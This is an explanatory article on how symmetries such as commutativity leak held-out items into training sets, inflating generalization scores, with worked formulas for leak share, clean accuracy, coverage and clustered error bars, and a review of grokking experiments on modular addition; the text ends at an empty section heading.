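# Hidden Symmetry Leakage Between Training and Test Splits in Generalization Experiments

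## What held-out data is meant to show, and how a symmetry can defeat it

A machine learning model is a program that developers train on examples, called the training set. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, or label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A model can match its training set perfectly just by storing it, so developers hold back other examples, the test set, and score the model on those. The score is meant to show generalization, which is the ability to answer correctly on inputs that were absent from training. A generalization experiment is any study that measures this ability.

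Sometimes the answer to a held-out item follows from a training item by a simple transformation, such as reversing the order of two numbers. A model can then answer the held-out item correctly without having learned what the experiment was meant to measure. Symmetry leakage occurs when the data split puts one of these related items in the training set and the other in the test set.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that this works because a finished model does not depend on the test sample, so its average error there is an ordinary estimate of a mean. The same average over the training set is biased, because the training set shaped the model. The EU's AI Act relies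 on the same idea, defining "testing data" in the European Commission's *Article 3* as data that provide "an independent evaluation" of a system. With symmetry leakage, the test data lose this independence but still appear to have it.

Most experiments use a random split, in which each item goes to training or test by chance, regardless of its relation to other items.

### The addition table modulo 5

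Adding modulo 5 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5. For example, 2+4 makes 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. With the numbers 0 to 4, there are 25 possible questions, one for each cell of a 5-by-5 addition table.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
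| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a random split hides five cells, 2+4, 0+3, 3+2, 4+0 and 1+1, and shows the other twenty. Three programs are then tested on the hidden cells. A memorizer stores the visible cells and guesses at anything else, so it scores 20% on average. An adder applies the rule for addition and scores 100%. A swapper also stores the visible cells, but when a question is missing from its store, it looks up the same question in reverse. It finds 4+2, 3+0, 2+3 and 0+4 and has to guess only at 1+1, so it scores 84% on average.

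The swapper has learned no addition, despite a score that looks like near mastery. It still scores 84% when the table is filled with random digits mirrored across the diagonal. A learner that ignores order can get the answer to 2+4 from 4+2, so holding out only one of them doesn't hide the answer.

### Symmetries and orbits

A symmetry is a transformation of an input that leaves its correct label unchanged or changes it in a known way. Addition is invariant under swapping the two numbers, meaning that the answer stays the same. It is equivariant under raising the first number by one, meaning that the answer changes in a known way. The answer always rises by one (modulo 5), so 3+4=2 follows from 2+4=1.

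*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) gives the formal version for tables of this type. A group here is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the combination of any two. A group action is the way these transformations move the cells around, where applying two in a row has the same effect as applying their combination. If *g* is a transformation and *x* a cell, then *gx* is the cell where *x* lands. A function *f* is invariant when *f(gx) = f(x)* for every *g* and *x*. The orbit of *x* is the set of cells it can reach, {*gx* : *g* in the group}.

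The smallest nontrivial group here has two members, doing nothing and swapping the two numbers. The orbit of (2,4) is {(2,4), (4,2)}, while (1,1) is alone in its orbit because swapping leaves it unchanged. The table divides into ten pairs and five singles.

Tomàs and colleagues add a shift, which takes one from the second number and gives it to the first. Repeated shifts carry (2,4) to (3,3), (4,2), (0,1), (1,0) and back to (2,4). For a prime modulus *p*, swaps and shifts together make 2*p* transformations, ten here, and they link all cells with the same answer. The table now has only five orbits of five cells each. Adding the equivariant step of raising the first number by one joins all 25 cells into a single orbit.

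So whether a test item leaks depends on which symmetries one counts, and mathematics alone does not settle that choice. If all of them count, every cell leaks and no experiment on addition is possible. But a program that can apply the equivariant steps to one known cell can already add, because those steps are the rule. Knowing that the inputs can be swapped is much less than knowing addition, since order doesn't matter in multiplication or in picking the larger of two numbers either. There is therefore good reason, when testing whether a model has learned to add, to count the swap as a leak and leave the steps as the thing to learn. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice by treating *f(a,b) = f(b,a)* as knowledge about the task, which makes the second cell of a pair less surprising once the first is known.

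A test item is leaked if its label follows from a training item, either by a known transformation or because the two items are nearly identical. In the split above, four of the five hidden cells leak under the swap.

### From a relation to an inflated score

Leakage inflates a score only if the training set contains an item related to the test item, the test item's label follows from that related item, and the learner uses the relationship. Many warnings about leakage address only the first condition, but some measured cases show that it is not sufficient.

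Splitting related items between training and test sets may raise the test score very little if one item's label is little help in predicting another's. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared two ways of splitting 2,048 image patches. One assigned patches at random, so patches of the same scene landed in both sets, and the other kept each scene in a single set. Over 30 runs, the average AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.913 with the random split and 0.903 with whole scenes, a gap smaller than the ordinary variation from one split to the next. This is only one dataset, and the study rightly omitted a significance test because the splits overlapped. Still, the result suggests that knowing which scene a patch comes from is little help in predicting whether that patch has changed.

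A model can fail to use a symmetry that links test labels to training labels. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and planted known test items in the training text to see the effect of each exposure. Some items came from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a gap and two candidate words. Its items come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers, like "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". This is an equivariance, since anyone who knows one answer can get the other by flipping it. When only one item of each pair was planted, the models did worse on its partner than on items with no planted relative, presumably because the resemblance pulled them towards the memorized answer. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice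 exam across many subjects, scored at chance on the originals.

These are small models that saw modest amounts of text, so their failures are weak evidence about larger ones. But learners also fail to derive answers that their training data implies in cleaner settings, such as modular addition. Tomàs and colleagues trained a kernel method, which predicts from similarity to stored examples, on the addition table modulo 61 with only the diagonal hidden (0+0, 1+1 and so on). Each hidden cell shared its answer with 60 visible ones, all reachable by shifts, yet test accuracy was close to zero.

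Another benchmark in the Hubble experiments, ELLie, tests whether a model can recover words omitted from a sentence. Models trained without planted ELLie items scored near 0. Models trained with them scored above 50% even on unplanted items, which Wei and colleagues traced to the many items that share a first sentence with a planted one. Some of the gain may come from learning the form of the answer, which is plausible given the near-zero baseline. Either way, the unplanted items were no longer an untouched comparison, and the team stopped using ELLie for that purpose.

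The same learner can also miss a symmetry at first and use it later in training. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tracked how much a network's predictions disagree on inputs related by a symmetry, such as *a+b* and *b+a*. The networks first memorized their training cells, and test accuracy became perfect only after that disagreement had fallen below a threshold. The leaked items stay the same throughout such a run, but their effect on the score can change as training proceeds. Tian and colleagues found that a network that generalizes late under a random split (grokking) stays at low accuracy when both cells of every pair are on the same side of the split.

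Counting the leaked items therefore shows how much of a score is open to doubt, but not how much of it is false.

### Two claims that a test score may support

The modest claim is that the model will do well on more data drawn the same way. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a test score to support this claim: the test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. These conditions don't rule out duplicates in themselves. If the swapper's users only ever ask it for cells of this one table, the five hidden cells are the only unfamiliar ones it will face. Those users will get exactly 84% on them, and it doesn't matter to them how the program arrives at its answers.

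A test score poorly predicts performance in use when related items are common in the dataset but rare in practice. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) makes this point about near-duplicates, which differ only in details irrelevant to the label, such as the comments in a copied source file. Programmers paste copied code rather than retype it, so the test set for a code-completion tool should exclude duplicates. But a tool for deciphering deliberately obscured programs will repeatedly be given the same copied libraries, so a test set without duplicates would misrepresent the programs it has to handle. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) applies the same condition when it defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and labels that will be missing from the distribution about which scientists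 make their claims.

The clearest examples come from medicine. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 snippets of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim concerns new patients. A random split puts snippets from the same person in both the training and test sets. Repeating the split many times gives reassuringly similar scores, because every repetition tests the model on people who are also in its training data, which is easier than testing it on new patients.

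The ambitious claim is that the model learned the rule, which is a claim about how it gets its answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports inferences beyond expected error only when combined with further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. Here, we must assume that no method much simpler than the rule would have earned the same score. Leaked items make that assumption false, because the swapper and the adder both score 100% on a test made up entirely of leaked cells, however many cells it contains.

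*Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) reports a less artificial case, in which models predict attributes of concepts. The models scored well under a random split, but their scores also tracked how the concepts group into categories, which suggests that the models relied on category membership rather than abstracting the attribute. As a hypothetical example, a model might predict that a held-out animal has fur because the training set contained many other mammals. This would work well enough for more mammals but would be poor evidence that the model had learned the attribute in general. As *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes, the split determines which forms of generalization an evaluation measures.

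### Neighbouring problems, and where leaked items come from

Contamination is the presence of test items, or of equivalents to them, in a model's training data. When the copy is verbatim, the memorizer can recall the item without relying on a symmetry. However, *Data Contamination* (2022) mixed labelled test items into language models' training text and found that memorizing an item did not guarantee better performance on it later. A text search can find verbatim copies, but it can miss equivalents. A search of the training cells for "2+4" finds nothing, even if they contain "4+2".

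Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item when the two are worded differently but share the same logical core, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For a learner that ignores order, 4+2 is a semantic duplicate of 2+4.

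Superficial cues are a separate problem. Suppose every cell whose answer is 1 were printed in red in both the training and test sets. A program could then answer those cells by colour. It would not need a cell's twin in training, so it would still succeed after the experimenter put both cells of every swapped pair on the same side of the split, which is enough to stop the swapper. Hardt lists models that exploit such artifacts of the data among the ways test scores become misleading.

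Leaked items get into a test set in different ways. Some come from an exact symmetry in the task, such as addition giving the same sum in either order. Others are near-duplicates in collected data, which occur because people copy files and photograph the same thing twice. Experimenters also create copies themselves when they enlarge a dataset by rotating, flipping or rewording its items (augmentation) and then split the enlarged dataset at random.

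## How to calculate how much of a test set leaks

The share of test items that a random split leaks depends on orbit size and the fraction of the data used for training. It doesn't depend on the model, so an experimenter can calculate it before training.

### The chance that a test item has a partner in training

Suppose that each item goes to training with probability *p*, independently of the others, and take a test item from an orbit of *k* items. It has *k* − 1 partners. Each partner misses the training set with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. If one partner is enough to work out the label, the test item leaks in every other case:

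leak probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

Swapping two numbers gives orbits of two, and the formula then reduces to *p*. A 50/50 split therefore leaks half of the paired test items, and an 80/20 split leaks 80% of them. With larger orbits, the same split leaks a larger share. For example, a square grid of symbols has up to eight versions, because it has four rotations and each has a mirror image.

| Orbit size | 10% in training | 50% in training | 80% in training |
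|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **4** | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| **8** | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |

When each orbit has eight items, a training set of 10% of the data leaks about 52% of the test items. At 80%, only about one test item in 78,000 has no partner in training.

The formula slightly underestimates leakage when the experimenter fixes the number of training items, as most do. In the 5-by-5 addition table, 20 of the 25 cells were visible. The partner of a hidden off-diagonal cell is one of the other 24 cells, so it is visible with probability 20/24, or 0.83, whereas the formula gives 0.80. On average, a split of that table leaks 3.3 of the five hidden cells, so the example with four leaked cells was a little worse than average. The difference is negligible in a table with thousands of cells.

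Orbits in collected data usually vary in size, so the expected leak is the average leak probability over all items, counting an item without relatives as zero. Allamanis calculated this for ten collections of source code, with 60% of the files going to training, and got values from 5.7% to 77.8%. One of them, Java-Large, has about 1.86 million files, including 195,000 groups of near-duplicates averaging 2.9 files each. So about 30% of its files have a near-duplicate, and a random split leaks 24.1% of the test files.

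### Addition modulo 97

The best-known grokking experiments use a larger addition table, with the numbers 0 to 96. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The 97 cells on the diagonal have no partner, and the other 9,312 cells form 4,656 swapped pairs. Tian and colleagues adopted OpenAI's setup, which puts a random half of the cells in the training set.

On average, a quarter of the pairs land wholly in training, a quarter land wholly in the test set, and the split separates the remaining half. The test set then looks like this:

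| Test cells | Expected number | Partner in training? |
|---|---|---|
| From separated pairs | 2,328 | Yes |
| From pairs wholly in the test set | 2,328 | No |
| On the diagonal | 48.5 | No |
| **Total** | **4,704.5** | |

The swapper, which has only a lookup table and the swap rule, correctly answers all 2,328 cells from separated pairs. It guesses the rest with a 1 in 97 chance of being right, which adds about 24 correct answers. Its expected score is 2,352 out of 4,704.5, or 50.0%. A memorizer without the swap rule scores about 1%.

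The swapper's score varies little between random splits. The number of separated pairs has a standard deviation of about 34, so the score is within 1.5 percentage points of 50% for about 95% of splits.

The right baseline for a random half-and-half split of this table is therefore 50%, not the 1% expected from guessing. A network can score 50% by learning only its training cells and the swap. About half of the test cells have no partner in the training set, so a network that scores 100% must have learned something more, though that could still be another shortcut.

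### Recovering the clean accuracy

Let *L* be the share of test items that leaked. The overall accuracy *A* is an average of the accuracy on leaked items and the accuracy on the others (the clean accuracy), weighted by their shares:

A = L × a_leaked + (1 − L) × a_clean

Solving for the clean accuracy gives:

a_clean = (A − L × a_leaked) / (1 − L)

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test set in which 80% of the items leaked, and it gets every leaked item right. The leaked items contribute 80 of its 90 points. The other 10 points come from the 20% of items that didn't leak, so its clean accuracy is 50%.

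If the model missed some of the leaked items, its accuracy on the clean items must be higher to produce the same score. With 95% accuracy on leaked items, the clean accuracy in this example rises to 70%. With 90% accuracy on leaked items, the clean accuracy is also 90%, and the score is not inflated. Assuming perfect accuracy on leaked items thus gives the lowest clean accuracy that fits the score. The assumption matters more as *L* grows, because each point of error in a_leaked changes the answer by *L*/(1 − *L*) points, or four points here. Identifying the leaked items and scoring them separately is much safer.

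Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured this overlap in three benchmarks of factual questions. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, annotators looked for a training question that asked the same thing and had the same answer. In Natural Questions, a set of search engine queries, they found one for 32.5% of the sample. T5-11B, a language model that answers without retrieving documents, scored 36.6% on the whole test set and 77.2% on the repeated questions. The formula gives a clean accuracy of about 17%. Assuming perfect accuracy on the repeated questions would have given 6%, which is far too low.

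Lewis and colleagues also ran a question-answering counterpart of the swapper. For each test question, it found the most similar training question and returned that question's answer. It scored 26.7%, just above the 26.5% scored by BART, a language model trained on the same questions. A lookup baseline like this takes little compute and shows how much of a benchmark a program can pass by repeating training answers.

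Leakage can also hide differences between models. Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering, scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, about 15 points ahead of T5-11B. It scored 71.3% on the repeated questions, which was worse than T5-11B. By the formula, its clean accuracy is about 42%, 25 points ahead of T5-11B's.

The clean accuracy may be lower than what a model would have scored on the whole test set without leakage, because the clean items may be harder. Lewis and colleagues, for example, expected common answers, such as countries, to be rarer among test questions whose answers never appear in training. Isolating the effect of leakage requires scoring the same test items with and without their relatives in the training set.

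*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on photographs of discarded data-center hardware. It defines the leakage rate as the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, which is 0.75 for a random split of its data and zero for its grouped split. The grouped split withheld near-duplicates of 37% of the test images, and the team used these to measure how much leakage raises accuracy. The gain was 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test images, but less than 0.1 points when people had. The labelling model probably made the same mistakes on both copies of an image, and memorizing a wrong training label helps only if the test label is wrong in the same way.

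### Training coverage

The leak share describes the test set. The corresponding measure for the training set is training coverage, the share of all possible items that are in the training set or can be derived from it by the stated symmetry.

Consider an *m*-by-*m* table with the swap as its symmetry. A diagonal cell is covered only if it is itself in the training set, which has probability *p*. An off-diagonal cell is uncovered only if both it and its partner are missing, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Its chance of being covered is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². Since the diagonal makes up 1/*m* of the table, the expected coverage is:

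coverage = *p*/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)(2*p* − *p*²)

For *m* = 97 and *p* = 0.5, this gives 0.747, so half of the table determines about three quarters of it. A grouped split with the same number of training cells covers only half, because partners always stay together, so no hidden cell can be derived. Training sets of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how much of the table they determine, which is why Tian and colleagues use coverage to compare the splits in their grokking experiments.

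Their formula, given above, doesn't quite match their definition. They define coverage as the fraction of orbits with at least one member in training, but the formula counts cells. The diagonal makes up 97 of the 9,409 cells and 97 of the 4,753 orbits, so counting orbits gives it about twice the weight and yields a coverage of about 0.745.

This hardly matters for a table of that size, but it can matter for a small one. In the 5-by-5 example, the visible cells and their swapped counterparts cover 24 of 25 cells (0.96) and 14 of 15 orbits (0.93).

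When coverage counts cells, it equals *p* + (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the fraction of the table's cells used for training and *L* is the leak share. The second term is the contribution of the leaked test cells. For the table modulo 97, coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.495, which is again 0.747.

### Why related test items make error bars too narrow

When the test set contains related items, a model that gets one right will often get the others right too, so each extra related item adds less information than an unrelated one would. The usual standard error doesn't account for this, so it can make the score look more precise than it is even when nothing has leaked from training.

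The size of the error depends on the intra-cluster correlation, written *ρ*. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Take *n* test items in clusters of *k*, where each item's score has variance *σ*². If the items were independent, the average score would have variance *σ*²/*n*. But each item has *k* − 1 relatives in the test set, and its score has a covariance of *ρσ*² with each of theirs. Adding these terms multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect:

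design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

At *ρ* = 0, the design effect is 1 and the usual error bar is correct. At *ρ* = 1, the design effect is *k*, and a whole cluster provides only as much information as one item.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for an Anthropic model on MGSM, a school mathematics test with 250 clusters of ten questions. Each cluster is one problem in different languages. The usual standard error was 0.86 percentage points, and the clustered standard error was 1.62. The ratio is 1.88, so the design effect is about 3.5 and *ρ* is about 0.28 (1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52). The 2,500 questions therefore give about the same precision as 700 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.7 to ±3.2 points.

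The correction varies a lot between benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

A weak correlation can matter if the clusters are large. With *ρ* = 0.01, the standard error grows by 4% for clusters of ten but more than triples for clusters of 1,000. When clusters differ in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size for *k* if the sizes vary little, or the largest size to be cautious. Miller's method doesn't require choosing *k* because it calculates the covariance directly from every pair of scores in the same cluster.

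This correction matters more for grouped splits, because they keep related cells on the same side of the split. If a model always gives the same answer to *a*+*b* and *b*+*a*, a grouped test set of 4,704 cells from the table modulo 97 contains only about 2,400 independent questions.

### How much data a known symmetry can save

A symmetry that spoils a test can also help a learner, because one label gives the answers for a whole orbit. If a fraction *p* of an addition table is in training, each training cell covers about 2 − *p* cells on average (ignoring the diagonal). This is close to 2 for a very small training set but only 1.5 when half the table is in training, because more of the training cells are partners of each other. For larger orbits, the upper limit is the orbit size. With orbits of eight and 10% of the items in training, each training item covers 5.7 items on average.

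*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proves a similar result for continuous data. If the symmetries form a finite group with |*G*| members, *n* training items are worth *n* × |*G*| items to a learner with the symmetry built in. When the input is a set of five objects whose order doesn't matter, the group has 120 members, so the learner can need far fewer training items. The error falls by less than a factor of |*G*|, because in the paper's bound it shrinks more slowly than the data grows.

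The theorem applies to kernel ridge regression, a similarity-based method that penalizes complicated functions. It assumes that the similarity measure treats all members of an orbit as the same input. It also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from a smooth, bounded space, such as the surface of a sphere, and that the true function is smooth and exactly invariant. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an ordinary neural network will discover a symmetry and make the same saving.

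Even under such assumptions, the full saving may require a lot of data. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) proved an earlier version for functions on a sphere in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. In their version, the gain approaches the group size only as the training set grows, because symmetry rules out few of the simplest functions. For example, a constant function is invariant under every group, so knowing the symmetry doesn't help in learning it. Among more complicated functions, the invariant share falls towards 1/|*G*|.

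Later work extends the theory to augmentation, where the learner has no built-in symmetry but gets transformed copies of its training items. *Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) studies estimators that build a function as a weighted sum of *r* fixed components. Without augmentation, the error is proportional to *r*/*n*. Adding every transformed copy reduces this to *r*_inv/*n*, where *r*_inv is the number of components needed for invariant functions alone.

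For the table modulo 97, an arbitrary function has 9,409 values to learn and a symmetric one has 4,753. The ratio is 1.98, slightly less than the group size of 2, because swapping the inputs leaves the diagonal entries unchanged. For large groups, Tahmasebi and colleagues show that a random sample of about *r*/*r*_inv transformations achieves nearly the full statistical gain. However, making the learner exactly invariant through augmentation generally requires the whole group.

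The gain also depends on how a learner uses the symmetry. One alternative is to convert every input to its canonical form, a single representative of its orbit, before giving it to the model. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) finds that the error bounds for such models are at best equal to those for invariant models and at worst equal to those for models without the symmetry. These upper bounds may be loose, but the paper also reports experiments in which averaging over the group did better than using canonical forms.

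*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) measures the complexity of a classification problem across orbits rather than individual inputs. If the group puts every input in a single orbit, this measure is at most one, however many rules the learner could otherwise express.

Learning can remain computationally hard even when it needs less data. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) shows that some functions computed by small neural networks are hard to learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, even when their invariance is known in advance. In many of its bounds, the symmetry reduces the computation by a factor proportional to the group size, which is too little to make these problems tractable.

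## Commutative tables and the grokking experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small neural networks to fill in the missing cells of operation tables, including the one for addition modulo 97. They wrote each cell as an equation, *a* ∘ *b* = *c*, and gave every number its own arbitrary symbol. The network therefore started with no information about the order of the numbers and could learn about them only from the equations in its training set. For each run, the team trained the network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

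The network was a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 parameters. On division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, it fitted the training cells in under 1,000 steps. It barely generalized before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get the held-out cells right. Many later studies of this delay reused the setup, including its random split.

### Why symmetric operations need less data

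Power and colleagues measured how much of the table the network needed to generalize within 100,000 steps for about a dozen operations. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as *x*+*y* and *x*²+*xy*+*y*², tended to need less data than similar operations that don't, such as *x*−*y* and *x*²+*xy*+*y*²+*x*, where the extra *x* breaks the symmetry.

Commutativity helps in two ways when the split is random. One affects only the score. With 30% of the table in training, a network that has learned just the swap already gets about 30% of the test cells right. The other increases how much the network can learn, since 30% of the cells determine about 51% of the table. Power and colleagues plotted the best accuracy over all held-out cells, so their curves combine the two effects, except near 100%, where the network must also be getting the clean cells right.

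Some of these operations have symmetries besides the swap. The value of *x*²+*y*² also stays the same when either number changes sign, so most of its orbits contain eight cells. A half-and-half split then leaks more than 99% of the test cells to a learner that can use the whole orbit.

Power and colleagues cautioned that the advantage of symmetric operations may come partly from the transformer architecture. A transformer marks each symbol's place in the equation by adding a positional embedding, a set of numbers, to the symbol's own code. It can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring these embeddings.

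Comparing addition with subtraction shows why the caution is justified. Because *a*−*b* equals *a*+(−*b*), the subtraction table is the addition table with its columns reordered. The two tables contain the same amount of information, and because the symbols are arbitrary, the tables would be equally hard for a network with separate weights for each position to learn. A transformer uses the same symbol codes in both positions, which makes addition easier. If subtraction needs more data, the reason must therefore lie in the network.

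### A pause near one half

Pope (2022) offered an explanation of grokking in *Hypothesis*, posted on 8 February 2022 to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In the comments, Tom Lieberum and Rohin Shah discussed Lieberum's replication on modular addition. Lieberum's network fitted its training cells after about 500 steps, but its validation accuracy started to rise at the same time. Lieberum wondered whether this happened because the split put *x*+*y* in training and *y*+*x* in validation.

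Shah pointed out that validation accuracy reached "almost 0.5" by the time training accuracy reached 1. That is about what a network would score if it had learned only commutativity. On this reading, the real grokking came later, around step 1,500.

Shah's figure agrees with the 50% baseline for a half-and-half split, but it is a single overall score from one informal run. A network could also score 0.5 by being right about half the time on every kind of cell, so the leaked cells must be scored separately to tell the two cases apart. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) does this for addition modulo 61. With a random 33% of the table in training, between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 held-out cells had their swapped partner in training (the formula predicts about 810), and the paper tracks accuracy on these cells and on the clean cells as separate curves.

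There is better evidence that networks can learn that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged before they learn the rest of addition. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a network gave both cells of a swapped pair the same answer, right or wrong. They compared this with its agreement on other pairs of cells that share a correct answer, such as 2+4 and 3+3. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 100, agreement rose earlier on swapped pairs than on the others. Copying a training answer can't explain the result, because both cells of each swapped pair were in the test set.

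Other networks show no such early stage. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, compared predictions for *a*+*b* and *b*+*a* on training cells. Under standard training, the network did not follow the commutative rule until it grokked. When they perturbed the training, it followed the rule as soon as it fitted the training set. A pause near 0.5 is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence doesn't mean a split is free of leaks.

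### Keeping one copy of each pair

The most direct way to remove the leak is to delete one cell of every swapped pair before splitting the table. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (Salah and Yevick, 2024) did this for addition modulo 53, keeping only the cells whose second number is at least as large as the first. Its plain two-layer network had separate inputs for the first and second numbers. Trained on half of the remaining cells, the network reached a peak test accuracy of 0.85.

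Deleting the copies also halves the dataset, so Salah and Yevick tried two more variations. One raised the modulus to 75, which restores roughly the original number of cells. The other kept the modulus at 53 and put 80% of the cells in training. The cell counts and coverage in this table follow from their settings.

| Table | Training share | Training cells | Share of distinct pairs covered | Result |
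|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modulo 53, both orders** | 50% | 1,404 | 0.74 | Generalizes |
| **Modulo 53, one order** | 50% | 715 | 0.50 | Peaks at 0.85 |
| **Modulo 75, one order** | 50% | 1,425 | 0.50 | Well above 0.85, but below 1 |
| **Modulo 53, one order** | 80% | 1,145 | 0.80 | Generalizes |

Deleting the copies made the test harder to pass by a shortcut, but it also removed information the network could have used to learn the rule. The fall from 1 to 0.85 therefore does not measure how much of the original score was due to leakage. The swapper would score about 2% on the reduced table, because no test cell has a partner, so a network that scores 0.85 has learned a great deal about addition. The original network also got nearly all of its clean cells right.

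The modulo 75 run partly separates these effects. It has about as many training cells as the full table modulo 53 and recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it, so the number of cells does not fully predict the result. Coverage does not either, because accuracy rose while coverage stayed at 0.50.

The deletion rule may also have made some cells unusually hard. When the smaller number always comes first, 52 appears in first position only in 52+52. If that cell is in the test set, the training set has no examples with 52 in first position. The ten rows and ten columns with the fewest cells contain about 8% of the reduced table, so this scarcity could account for a good part of the missing accuracy. Keeping a randomly chosen copy of each pair would have avoided the problem.

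Salah and Yevick also removed all cells in which the numbers differ by 1, 2, 5 or 8. This had no effect on grokking when both orders of each pair were present. With only one order, it prevented grokking at a 50% training share, and the network reached 0.984 at 80%. The second copy of each pair seems to have let the network tolerate the loss of other cells.

### Keeping both copies on the same side

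Tian and colleagues kept the whole table modulo 97 and used the same transformer, optimizer and settings as in the run that had grokked on a random split. They changed only the split, assigning each swapped pair to training or validation as a unit, which gave halves of 4,705 and 4,704 cells. Over ten random seeds, each with a different split, validation accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 passes through the training data.

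As with the deleted copies, leaked test cells can't explain the whole difference, because the network that grokked on a random split also got almost all of its clean cells right. The grouped split prevented grokking by changing the training set, whose coverage fell from about 0.75 to 0.50.

To test this account, they varied coverage in two ways. They first used random splits with smaller training sets:

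| Share of cells in training | Coverage | Complete grokking? |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.747 | Yes |
| **45%** | 0.695 | Yes |
| **40%** | 0.637 | No |
| **35%** | 0.575 | No |
| **30%** | 0.508 | No |
| **25%** | 0.436 | No |

Then they held the training set at half the table and varied the share of pairs that stayed together. The last column gives a simple count for comparison. A separated pair is fully covered and a pair that stays together is covered half the time, so coverage is about 1 − *s*/2 when a share *s* of pairs stays together.

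| Share of pairs kept together | Coverage reported | Complete grokking? | Coverage by simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.500 | No | 0.50 |
| **90%** | 0.550 | No | 0.55 |
| **80%** | 0.599 | No | 0.60 |
| **70%** | 0.648 | No | 0.65 |
| **60%** | 0.680 | Yes | 0.70 |
| **50%** | 0.747 | Yes | 0.75 |

Grokking appeared between coverages of 0.637 and 0.695 in the first series and between 0.648 and 0.680 in the second. A single threshold anywhere from 0.648 to 0.680 would fit both series.

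The 0.680 is slightly odd, because counting gives 0.70 for that row and agrees with every other row to within 0.003. Tian and colleagues calculated these values from the splits they actually drew, so the split may have kept about 64% of pairs together instead of 60%, or the figure may be a mistake. The conclusion holds either way, because the two intervals would match even more closely with 0.70.

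The two series also rule out two simpler explanations. The number of training cells can't explain the results, since the network grokked on 4,234 randomly chosen cells but failed on 4,704 cells when 70% of the pairs stayed together. The share of separated pairs doesn't predict the outcome either, because it was about 48% in the random split that failed at 40% training and only 40% in the split that succeeded with 60% of pairs together. Coverage was higher in both of the successful runs than in either of the failed ones.

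However, the 0.65 coverage threshold is specific to this training setup and is not a general requirement for learning addition. Tian and colleagues did not use weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on one of their tasks, compared with most other changes they tried. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses weight decay for its transformers and induces grokking modulo 97 with a random 20% of the table, a coverage of only about 0.36.

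The runs also weaken some claims about how to recognize grokking from inside a network. Earlier work had associated grokking with sudden spikes in the training loss, but these spikes also occurred in the runs that never generalized. Those runs even showed faint versions of the wave-like patterns that a network develops when it solves modular addition.

### A learner that fails with 98% of the table

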